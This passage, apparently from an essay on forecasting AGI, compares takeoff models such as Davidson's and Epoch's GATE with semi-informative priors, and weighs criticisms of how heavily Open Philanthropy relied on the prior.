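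Davidson's later model of AI takeoff and Epoch AI's GATE have no comparable measure of taste. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, both divide research into many tasks and estimate how much more computing power AI needs to go from doing 20% of the tasks to doing all of them. The share of automated tasks and the available computing power determine the total research input, which an equation much like Jones's turns into better software.

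Both models reduce the value of extra researchers who work at the same time, and falling quality could be part of that penalty. A comment in the discussion of *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* points out that the name "parallelization penalty" suggests only duplicated effort, while the mathematics seems to cover more. The discussion also mentions that new talent entering AI helps to offset diminishing returns. You can't tell from a single exponent how much of the loss comes from duplication and how much from weaker recruits, so using it as a quality weight will probably overcorrect.

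These models give much earlier dates than Davidson's prior, whose median lies beyond 2100. His takeoff model originally gave a date around 2040, and with newer data on computing power and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. The dates are earlier mainly because both models start from an estimate of how much computation AGI needs, which is evidence that a semi-informative prior leaves out.

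### Who still uses the prior?

Recent reviews of forecasting methods barely cover effort-based priors. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues discuss expert opinion, informed intuition, AI companies' revenue, comparisons with the brain's computation, and trends in benchmark scores, but don't mention semi-informative priors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND largely drafted by language models and checked by people, has sections on surveys, prediction markets, compute-based models and trend extrapolation, but none on semi-informative priors.

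Sarma and colleagues criticize the methods they do cover. The field has no record of forecasts that have come due, so nobody can check how well any method is calibrated, and they want independent researchers to test the influential models. They also suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% for the work that Claude leads is a looser measure than automation, because people still supervise that work.

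Another complaint, made by some people in AI safety, is that funders such as Open Philanthropy expected AGI much later than most safety researchers did, partly because they gave Davidson's prior far too much weight. It is hard to establish how much weight the prior had. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* notes that Karnofsky's summary of the evidence didn't say how much each source counted, and that six of the nine pieces it linked to concerned Open Philanthropy's own analyses. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, with some inside view of the organisation, says its median forecast around 2020 was roughly 30 years. That matched the report that compared AI with the brain, while the semi-informative prior was, as far as they recall, significantly longer. If so, the prior may have made the estimate later but didn't determine it.

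The critics add that the prior failed a test when language models learned to pass for people in conversation, long a central goal of the field. Davidson has a partial answer, since a different milestone calls for a different first-trial probability, though he concedes that choosing one is highly subjective. But even a generous 1/100 a year, with headcount growing by 11%, would have implied at the end of 2020 only a 4.6% chance of reaching that milestone within five years. Reaching it would then favor a rival method that had given it a 50% chance by about eleven to one.
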